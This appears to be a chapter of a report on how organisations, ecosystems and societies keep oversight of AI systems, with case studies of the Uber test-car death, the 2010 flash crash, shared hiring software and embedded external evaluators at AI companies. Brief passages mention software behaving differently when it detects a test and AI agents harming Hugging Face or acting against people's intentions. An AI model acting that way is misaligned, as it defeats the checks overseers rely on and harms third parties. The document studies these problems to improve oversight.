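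The hospital may not have enough cases to see the pattern. Suppose the AI missed 5% of bleeds on scans from this make of scanner before the update and misses 10% now, and that the hospital scans 20 patients with bleeds on these machines each month. It should expect one miss a month before the update and two afterwards. But the old software would also miss two or more in about one month in four, so two misses would not be convincing evidence of a fault. If ten hospitals of the same size pooled their results, they would expect 10 misses a month before the update and 20 afterwards. The old software would miss 20 or more in fewer than one month in 200.

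The first hospital therefore needs information from other hospitals that use the same software, and they need its warning. The boundaries between organisations can also hide errors. Gaube and colleagues mention that hospitals may send scans taken at night to outside companies, which may use different AI systems. Unless the contract requires the company to share its records, the hospital's safety team cannot compare errors made at night with those made during the day.

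| Who | Information | Authority | Means | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The scan and the AI's output, but not the wider pattern | Over her own reports | Override, second opinion | For the report, but not for a delay in the queue |
| Hospital safety team | Overrides and errors discovered later | Over the hospital's use of the AI | Restrict or suspend it | For later patients |
| Other hospitals | Their own errors, and warnings if anyone sends them | Over their own use | Restrict or suspend it | If the warning arrives quickly |
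| Supplier | Only what its customers report or share | Over the software | Correct or withdraw the update | For later patients in every hospital |
| Regulator | Test results, audits, incident reports | Over whether anyone may use the product | Refuse or withdraw approval, order changes | Before use if tests reveal the fault, otherwise usually after some harm |
| Public | Published figures, press reports | Indirect, through elected representatives | Laws, complaints, court cases | Mostly for future systems |

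The supplier has the most effective remedy because it can withdraw the update everywhere at once, but it depends on hospitals to learn of missed bleeds. If the hospitals keep their figures to themselves and assume the supplier is checking, nobody is in the loop for this fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described a similar problem with weapons, where programmers understand a weapon's limits but commanders are responsible for it. A reporting duty could help if it specified who must tell the supplier about a missed bleed and how soon.

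The public is furthest from the scan. A patient may not know that software decided her place in the queue, and cannot see whether other patients had the same delay. Citizens have no authority over the hospital's software, but they can press for laws that require suppliers to publish error rates or regulators to test every major update. Such laws would come too late for patients scanned after the faulty update, but they could protect others from the next one.

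## How is an organisation kept in the loop?

An organisation is in the loop when its staff have routines for judging an AI system's output, and for changing the system or the work around it when the output proves wrong. Herrmann and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Keeping the organization in the loop*, argue that people can stay in control of AI only if the organisation around them makes this possible. They ask managers to give workers the authority and skill to control AI. They also want the organisation to keep deciding how much of its coordination, such as scheduling repairs, to hand over to AI.

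### Four loops around one warning

Herrmann and Pfeiffer studied predictive maintenance, in which software uses data from sensors on machines to warn of faults before a breakdown. One case was the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, which had about 1,500 staff. Four people involved in the project gave interviews in 2017. The software first applied rules that staff had written, and the team expected machine learning to replace this work. The other case was a much larger vehicle plant that introduced predictive maintenance from the top down. Herrmann and Pfeiffer derived four loops from these cases.

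*Using the AI* begins when a sensor reading crosses a threshold and the software issues a warning. The plant operator inspects the machine and decides whether to act, pass the warning on or reject it. If he is unsure, he takes the warning to a maintenance meeting. The company has to give him the right to reject a warning and settle in advance what happens if he is wrong. Herrmann and Pfeiffer want the company to guarantee that no employee is solely responsible for a decision made within agreed limits.

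*Customising the AI* means changing the software in response to false alarms and missed faults. Staff can adjust a threshold quickly, but retraining on new data may mean bringing back the developers. At the chassis plant, experienced operators could propose and test a change, which a more senior "key user" then approved or rejected. One possible test is to ignore a warning on purpose and see whether the machine fails. A failure could stop production, so the company has to authorise the test and accept the possible cost.

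*Doing the original task* means maintaining the machines. A team might patch a leaking pipe at once and replace it a week later, along with a larger part of the machine. Somebody has to find spare parts, and weekend work may need the agreement of the works council, which represents employees. The repair also helps the team learn whether the warning was right and what caused the fault.

*Responding to changes in context* covers any change that makes the old data a poor guide to current conditions. For example, a supplier may alter a part slightly, still within its specification, and so change the sensor readings. Somebody then has to decide whether to retrain the software or leave it unchanged for a while. If a customer later returns a defective product, the company may need to reconstruct the software's settings from the day the product was made to establish who is liable.

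The loops depend on one another. A loan officer who reverses a wrongful refusal has used the lending software well, but the mistake will recur unless somebody also changes how the software matches names.

In the workshop paper *Keeping the organization in the loop*, Herrmann (2025) goes further and claims that oversight is possible only if organisations combine technical measures with practices of this kind. The evidence is too weak to establish this. The interviews show what work the software created, and that a decision at the larger plant to control all the robots centrally caused costly technical problems, but they do not show that plants with all four loops have fewer breakdowns. In *Keeping the Organization in the Loop as a General Concept*, Herrmann and Pfeiffer (2023) extended the idea to medical imaging by reviewing published research. This review supports the categories more than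 it supports any claim about results.

### What workers gain from the effort

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes ten patterns for embedding AI in an organisation, using the chassis plant and a pump manufacturer as examples. Seven concern the arrangements around the AI: controlled workflows, central regulation, improvement from the shop floor, combination with older software, explanation as teamwork, company-wide learning, and regular discussion among specialists. In the other three, staff use the AI as a teammate, a powerful tool or a sparring partner. When it is a sparring partner, they solve a problem themselves before comparing their solution with the AI's.

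Using AI as a powerful tool takes the least effort. The plant operator gets some training, reads the software's output and draws her own conclusions. The company doesn't schedule meetings or set aside time for explanations. She gains autonomy, but she may have nobody to ask when she doesn't understand a warning, and her colleagues may never hear what she has learned.

Central regulation takes more coordination and benefits fewer people. Middle managers at the chassis plant considered it because they feared that operators would adjust the thresholds to save themselves work. Only a few key users would be allowed to change the system or assign the maintenance tasks it triggered, which would shift influence to them from the operators. Interviewees worried that key users would be overburdened and would not know the individual machines. The shop-floor alternative lets operators make provisional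 changes, which they review with foremen and specialists before making them permanent.

The pump manufacturer combined AI with older software, which took even more effort. Its AI looks for unusual patterns in data from customers' pumps, including signs of faults that no existing rule covers. When it flags a pattern, service technicians and data analysts try to work out the cause. If they succeed, they protect the customer's pump and add a rule to the older software, which can then display the reason for its next alarm. The work also teaches the technicians about data and the analysts about pumps. Staff also discussed passing the findings to the departments that design and build the pumps.

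Herrmann hypothesises that the more effort an organisation puts into integrating AI, the closer it comes to the goals of human-centred AI. He acknowledges that he has no empirical support for the patterns or for his scale for ranking effort. The argument is also somewhat circular. He counts interesting work as a gain, and correcting an unreliable AI creates a lot of interesting work, but a company should not keep a poor system for that reason.

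### When checking holds up the work

At the chassis plant, checking the software's warnings became a bottleneck during testing. The software produced many false alarms, and each warning required an on-site inspection, so operators collected the warnings and dealt with the most urgent first.

Hiring more checkers may be the wrong response. In an invented example, the software issues 30 warnings a day and each takes 20 minutes to check, so the inspections take 10 hours, which is more than one operator's shift. Of these warnings, 21 are false. If the team can adjust the software to remove half of the false warnings without losing real ones, the inspections take 6.5 hours. This work on the second loop gives the operator time to do the inspections properly without adding people to the first.

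Some interviewees preferred more automation, with the software scheduling the repair, assigning staff and ordering parts while one person approved each step for a whole series of machines. Operators objected that such a supervisor would lack the experience of daily maintenance. Herrmann expects the job to be monotonous and to encourage too much trust in the system. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn more generally that an organisation can keep human review in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it.

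Anthropic faced a similar bottleneck when it moved its coding agent's routine approvals to a second AI system, but this changed a product, so it does not show how a company performs after reorganising its own work. Herrmann's chapter also appeared in 2026, but it gives no figures for breakdowns or costs before and after a redesign, and the chassis interviews predate today's AI agents. The chapter and the interviews are better evidence of how a bottleneck forms than of which remedy works.

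### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives this sequence:

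| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards the place where she had put her phone. |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object. |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and then predicts that she will travel along the next lane. |
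| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second. |
| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel. |
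| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it did not recognise that Herzberg was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained operators to watch for them, but what people knew from using the system had not changed its design.

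Uber suppressed the braking because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator in Tempe received no alert when the one-second delay began. If the car still could not avoid the crash within Uber's braking limits after the delay, it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. Uber relied on the operator to do that. The chassis plant had false alarms too, but there a person received and investigated each warning before anything happened.

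Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

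The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that point. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and this long, uneventful supervision may have contributed, as Bainbridge's argument would suggest. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

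Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made recording simpler. It gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that the change came less than five months before the crash and that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. The second person's official job was to record events, but the NTSB believed that removing that person also removed a safeguard.

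Uber banned phone use and had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the crash, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Her managers had the authority and means to act, and the cameras could have given them the information they needed.

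The division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

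Uber resumed testing nine months later, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with two people in the car. Engineers had changed the radar frequency so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on, and removed the braking delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber could therefore overcome the obstacles that had led it to switch off Volvo's braking once it gave the work priority.

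Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She had broken a rule she knew, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible. But the case also fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone, since the people who removed the second operator and delayed the braking bore no criminal responsibility.

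### Can an organisation's readiness be scored?

A maturity model uses a series of stages to rate how far an organisation's abilities have developed. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (Winby and Xu, 2026) offers one for human-centred AI. It assesses how well an organisation applies principles such as transparency, human control and accountability, and whether its budget, governance, culture and feedback support them. A company can use the result to decide what to improve. For instance, it might make someone responsible for acting on reported errors.

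Such a score could miss whether staff follow an organisation's procedures. Before the crash, Uber had a phone ban, a three-week training course, a drug-testing policy and cameras in its cars, and an assessor who counted procedures would have given it credit for all of them. But supervisors rarely checked the video, and nobody asked the operator to take a drug test after the crash, although the policy required one. An assessor would need to see how often staff used each procedure and what changed as a result.

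Winby and Xu support their model with case studies, which can show that managers can use it. Validation would require evidence that organisations with higher scores later catch more errors or cause less harm than similar organisations with lower scores. Without that evidence, a high score mainly describes how a company is organised. Herrmann also proposes using his scale of effort to investigate maturity, but says researchers still need ways to measure whether the effort succeeds.

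### Cost, incentives and paperwork

Keeping an organisation in the loop is expensive. Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe, so putting a second operator in each would have required 40 more people on any shift that used all the cars. Herrmann replies that companies need not choose the most demanding pattern everywhere. A separate tool for one person's routine task needs less organisation than an unreliable system that several departments depend on. The possible harm should also matter, because a mistake on a public road can kill somebody, while a mistaken repair may waste an afternoon.

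Managers may still cut too much, because they see the saving immediately but rarely or never see the harm. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. A manager could easily have read that record as evidence that one operator was enough. Managers may also resist giving workers more say over AI. Herrmann concedes that wider participation brings in people with diverging interests, who can work against supervision from above.

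One remedy is to make people who do not have to meet the development targets responsible for raising objections. After the crash, Uber set up a safety department separate from development and testing, and let any employee ask for tests to stop. This helps only if senior managers listen, since the safety staff work for the same company. The NTSB also wanted Arizona to require companies to plan for inattentive operators before allowing them to test. The NTSB's chairman remained worried about the safety culture of numerous other developers, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

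Even a well-funded routine can become a formality. Herrmann and Pfeiffer's work on medical imaging led to a list of 27 management activities, and a company could assign an owner to each without improving any decisions. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people justify important decisions in their own words. This might make a reviewer think about a rare, difficult case, but a loan officer with three hundred files would soon paste the same sentence into each one.

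A manager can test a routine by following one reported error and finding out what changed, and how soon. The pump manufacturer's routine can pass this test, because a fault becomes a new rule in the software once staff understand it. After its earlier spot checks, Uber retrained or dismissed individual operators but did not start checking the rest regularly. Its new cameras sound a chime when the person driving looks away for several seconds, and send a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video and decides whether to act.

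## How is an ecosystem of organisations and AI systems kept in the loop?

An ecosystem is in the loop when somebody can see how the AI systems of different organisations affect one another and can step in before they do harm. Stock exchanges can do this by pausing trading for everyone. Nobody has comparable power over employers that screen applicants with the same software. The outside evaluators who now work inside AI companies can report a problem but cannot order anyone to fix it.

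Xu and Gao describe an ecosystem as people and intelligent agents working together through technological platforms towards a shared purpose. To keep it in the loop, they want an environment in which technology, human values and organisational structures "work in harmony" across organisations. They mention privacy, security, partnerships and compliance, and list how to resolve conflicts between suppliers' systems as a research topic. They do not say who should watch the ecosystem, what to measure or who could intervene. Their definition is also too narrow, because it requires a shared purpose and some of the clearest cases involve competitors.

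Systems that work well separately can do harm together in at least two ways. They can react to one another, as trading programs did in 2010, or many organisations can adopt the same system and repeat its mistakes.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down by more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Staff of the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their final findings on 30 September, the second of three reports listed on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. They reconstructed the crash roughly as follows, in New York time:

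1. At 2:32 pm a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon began to sell them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
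3. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:28, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading, over 27,000 contracts, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Hardly anyone was buying to keep.
4. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
5. Many firms' systems had meanwhile stopped trading individual shares, and some orders met "stub quotes", placeholder offers that nobody expects to use. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000.

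Duffy (2010), the chairman of the exchange's owner, told the US Senate what set off the pause. The price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, after several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points for less than a thousandth of a second. More than 250 firms were active on the exchange around that time.

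A risk manager at one of those firms could see that firm's orders and switch off its program, but could not see the circle of selling that the programs formed together. The fund company could have prevented its own part in the crash by setting a minimum price, but the volume that misled its program came from other firms, each with its own staff and limits.

The exchange could see all the orders for the E-Mini and had the authority to stop them. No human could have approved the pause in time, so people exercised control by choosing the rule beforehand. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery because it gave participants time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company was defending its own safeguard, but the timing in the regulators' account is consistent with its explanation.

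The pause covered only one exchange's market, while shares continued to trade elsewhere. The safeguards that followed had to apply across exchanges, because orders for a paused share could otherwise move to another exchange. Within weeks, the SEC told Congress that it was working with the exchanges to limit how far a share could move before trading paused. From June 2010, if the price of one of the largest companies' shares moved 10% within five minutes, trading in that share stopped for five minutes. Regulators later replaced this rule with price bands that block trades outside them, banned stub quotes, and lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in a day. The market-wide halt was triggered four times in March 2020.

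Finding the cause took much longer than stopping the fall. The regulators took almost five months to report, and in 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader near London whom the report had not mentioned. They said his large fake orders had contributed to the crash. An ecosystem may therefore need a way to stop a problem before anyone understands its cause.

### One system, many refusals

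The harm from organisations all using the same AI system is harder to notice. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given creditworthy applicant is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. If all five use the same software and data, and so make the same mistakes, the chance is one in 20. Each bank's error rate is 5% in both cases, so no bank could detect the difference from its own files.

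Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture". *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesised that sharing components makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere. One reason organisations share them, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that few can afford to build their own.

The best measurements come from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks. Its software recommends some applicants, and employers typically reject the rest. The company stores the game results for 330 days and reuses them if the person applies elsewhere, so one poor performance can count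 against an applicant at more than one employer.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every decision were independent and had that rejection rate, about 3% of people would be rejected for all four positions (0.418⁴) and about 0.02% for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a better baseline from each position's rejection rate, and the observed share of people rejected for every position was higher than that baseline too, for every number of applications.

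Some of this excess may reflect real differences between applicants, because a person who suits few jobs will be rejected more often under any selection method. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was no more common than expected by chance. But Kline's team designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so one would expect less repeated rejection than among real people. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess came from the shared supplier.

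When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. However, people tend to apply for similar jobs. Within a realistic range of jobs, an applicant would need to apply for 25 to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Language models may cause the same problem for employers that buy from different suppliers. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If firms chose applicants at random, the share whom nobody interviewed would be 0.75ⁿ for *n* firms, which quickly approaches zero as *n* grows. In the simulation, this share was somewhat higher when all firms used models from one company, or all used the latest models, than when each firm picked a model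 at random. The simulation did not consider whether applicants suited the jobs. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to different rates of exclusion between groups.

### Does uniformity leave more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that when firms hire using the same algorithm, a candidate rejected by one need not be rejected by all. The first firm's runner-up may be the best candidate left for the next. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job however the firms choose.

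A candidate's chance of going without a job can be the same whether firms share a ranking or each use their own. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C is last, and so goes without a job, in two of the six possible orders, or one third. If each firm has its own ranking, C goes without a job in 12 of the 36 combinations, which is also one third.

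The argument is sound for a fixed number of jobs in a single round of hiring. It is weaker for loans, because a bank that turns away a good borrower need not lend the money to someone else, so a shared mistake may reduce the number of loans. It is also weaker when hiring is repeated, because a shared ranking makes it more likely that the same person is rejected each time, and one person out of work for ten months may suffer more than ten people out of work for a month each. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on the pymetrics study, suggests that firms add some randomness to their screening so that more people reach a human recruiter. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this does little for someone who still doesn't get a job.

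Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that uniformity wastes information, which Raghavan had raised with Jon Kleinberg in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Each firm may gain by switching to the most accurate algorithm, yet the firms together may hire worse people, because a second, independent judgement would have found good candidates whom the shared algorithm underrates. This can happen even without a sudden change that makes the algorithm fail. Combining several algorithms into one could recover the lost information, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is feasible. A single employer has little reason to choose a less accurate tool for the sake of variety, so any remedy would have to come from outside the firm.

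### Who knows and who decides

Employers rarely build their own AI. In a common arrangement, one company provides a general language model, a software firm uses it to build a product that ranks applicants, and an employer uses that product.

| Party | What it can change | What it usually knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | The model's training, updates and withdrawal | How the model performs in general tests | Which decisions depend on the model, and how they turn out |
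| Firm that builds on it | Instructions, scoring and screens | Results across its customers | Why the model's behaviour changed after an update |
| Deployer | Whether to use the product and how to act on its scores | Its own applicants, and how those it hires perform | Whether other employers rejected the same people |

Suppose the provider releases an update that makes the model mark down applicants with career gaps. The provider knows about the update but not about the applicants. The software firm might notice, if it checks, that parents returning to work get lower scores. The employer can stop using the scores at once, but it sees only a normal-looking list of candidates. To keep control, the software firm needs notice of the update and time to repeat its tests, and the employer needs the results and a way to go back to the old version.

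Pymetrics built both the models and the product, but control was still divided awkwardly between the company and its clients. It trained a model for each client on the results of at least 50 of the client's current employees, and the client influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. Because pymetrics held the results for all its clients, only it could compare one applicant's results across employers, but each client decided whether pymetrics could collect the data on race and sex needed to check for discrimination.

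Pooling data can hide some harms. US regulators look for discrimination when a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Over all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position separately and found that 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An overseer therefore has to combine employers' records to find people whom everyone rejects, but also examine each employer's records separately to find whose model discriminates.

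Sharing such records is also risky, because a list of people whom other firms have rejected could become a blacklist. Giving the data to independent researchers, as pymetrics did, avoids handing it to competitors. Under their agreement, pymetrics also had no right to edit or veto the researchers' findings.

The division of duties in Article 14 of the AI Act works only if the provider and deployer each pass on what the other needs. Harm can also reach organisations outside the supply chain. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents harmed the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. A company in that position has no contract under which it could demand information beforehand.

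### Reporting and auditing

Incident reporting lets one organisation learn from another's failure. Xu lists several public collections, including the AI Incident Database, which holds more than 1,000 cases, and an incident monitor run by the OECD. He cites 233 reported incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than the year before. People also used AI more and journalists covered it more, so the rise does not show that AI became more dangerous.

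These collections work best for harm that somebody notices, such as a crash or a wrongful arrest. A person who is rejected ten times sees ten separate events and has no reason to report them as one. People also learn little from a report unless somebody can investigate it, and the company usually holds the evidence. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, set out the questions an outside investigation should answer after AI agents act against people's intentions, and the access investigators might need.

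Audits can find problems that nobody has reported, but what they find depends on what the auditor examines. In an earlier study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues examined the results of real applications to 1,746 positions and found discriminatory patterns. Both findings can be true, because a constraint that holds in training may not hold for the people who later apply.

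New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that the law had little effect, partly because employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them. Official guidance also lets auditors use data that a supplier has pooled from many employers, which can hide discrimination in particular positions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, evaluators have had much closer access to some of the companies that provide the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help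 malicious users or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier review for Anthropic, published in October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part |
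| METR's team at Anthropic | Like an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can remove non-public information |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay |

So far, evaluators with better access have published less of their evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the older, weaker access terms, and Anthropic removed nothing from it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) came later, from the team with employee-like access, and examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information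 that could speed up other developers. More was removed because the team had seen far more confidential material.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

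The access did produce a disagreement that outsiders could not have found on their own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

An evaluator inside one company sees only that company's systems, but many harms at this level arise between companies. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might notice a weakness they share, but its duty of confidentiality to each could make it hard to warn the other. Unlike the Chicago exchange, which could halt every trader in its market within a second, METR has no power over either company's models. If it reports that a model may have crossed a warning threshold, Anthropic or a government has to decide whether to hold the model back.

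## How is a society kept in the loop?

A society is in the loop when the people an AI system affects can negotiate its goals, have the agreed goals built into the system, and check that the system keeps to them. Since 2016, researchers and companies have asked the public how self-driving cars, a food charity's software and chatbots should behave. Some of the answers changed a system, but the organisations that asked the questions or run the systems kept the final decision.

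### A social contract for software

According to Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), a human in the loop has two jobs. She spots and corrects the system's mistakes, and she is accountable for any harm, which gives her a reason to be careful. Both jobs depend on people agreeing about what counts as a mistake. A pilot who supervises an autopilot can assume this agreement, because everybody on board wants to land safely.

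An operator who supervises the software of millions of cars cannot keep a society in the loop. If the software protects passengers by putting pedestrians at slightly more risk, she can check that it does so reliably, but she has no special right to decide whether it should. More training would not give her that right, because passengers and pedestrians have conflicting interests. The same difficulty arises with software that selects the news for millions of people or distributes work across an economy.

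Rahwan therefore thinks a society has to agree on two further things. One is how to trade values against each other, such as security against privacy. The other is which groups should benefit and which should bear the costs. He sums this up in an equation:

society in the loop = human in the loop + social contract

Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau developed different versions of the social contract, an old idea in political philosophy. It holds that a government's power is legitimate because the governed consent to it, in return for protection and the ability to cooperate with strangers. Rahwan argues that software with power over important parts of people's lives needs similar consent, even if a company runs it.

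The equation still includes a human in the loop, because somebody has to supervise the system while it runs. The public acts more slowly and less directly, as it does with government regulations. Citizens do not draft these regulations, but they can complain about them, campaign against them and vote out the people responsible.

### What stands in the way

Rahwan names three obstacles. One is that lawyers and ethicists are good at recognising a wrong but often cannot describe it in terms an engineer can use. Suppose a parliament requires loan software to be "fair". One engineer might make the software approve the same share of applicants from each group. Another might make it refuse the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group. When the groups differ in the share of members who can repay, the two programs will usually make different decisions.

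People also have to know what they would give up in a trade-off before they can negotiate it. A speed limit of zero would prevent every crash, but nobody could drive, so regulators settle on a limit the public will tolerate. The public can see that trade-off on a road sign, but in a self-driving car it may depend on hundreds of small design choices and can shift as the software learns.

One way to negotiate is to combine people's preferences with a voting rule. Another is to ask what people would accept if they did not know which person they would be, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Derek Leben applied it to cars that cannot avoid a crash. In an invented example, swerving gives the passenger a 90% chance of survival and the pedestrian 20%, while braking gives each of them 50%. Swerving saves more people on average (1.1 against 1.0), but under Leben's method the car brakes, because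 the worst-off person then has a 50% chance instead of 20%. The method needs no vote, but some people would reasonably prefer the higher average.

The third obstacle is checking that a system complies. Reading its source code reveals little, because discrimination often comes from the way a program interacts with its data. Rahwan wants auditors to examine behaviour instead, for example by sending invented job applications to hiring software. But software may behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's did when it limited cars' emissions only under test conditions. He therefore wants systems to be monitored in ordinary use too, partly by other software.

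### Forty million decisions about cars

Rahwan also worked on the Moral Machine, a website where, from June 2016, visitors chose which of two outcomes a self-driving car with failed brakes should bring about. The dilemmas came in sets of 13 and varied nine factors, such as the number of people, their ages and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

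Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. These preferences varied in strength between three broad groups of countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in the group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the group made up largely of Latin American countries.

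The Moral Machine experiment did not change how any car behaves. Awad and colleagues offered the results to carmakers and policymakers as information, and advised against treating them as the final word on what societies want. Visitors to the experiment's website preferred to spare the young, which directly conflicts with a German ethics commission's 2017 proposal that cars should make no distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn that the public will demand an explanation when a car sacrifices a child, but they do not say that the commission should change its rule.

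The website's visitors chose to take part, and they were probably more interested in technology than the general population. The dilemmas also assumed that the car can detect everyone's age and predict exactly who will die. The results are therefore more useful for predicting which accidents would cause outrage than for deciding how engineers should program a car.

### A charity shares out its food

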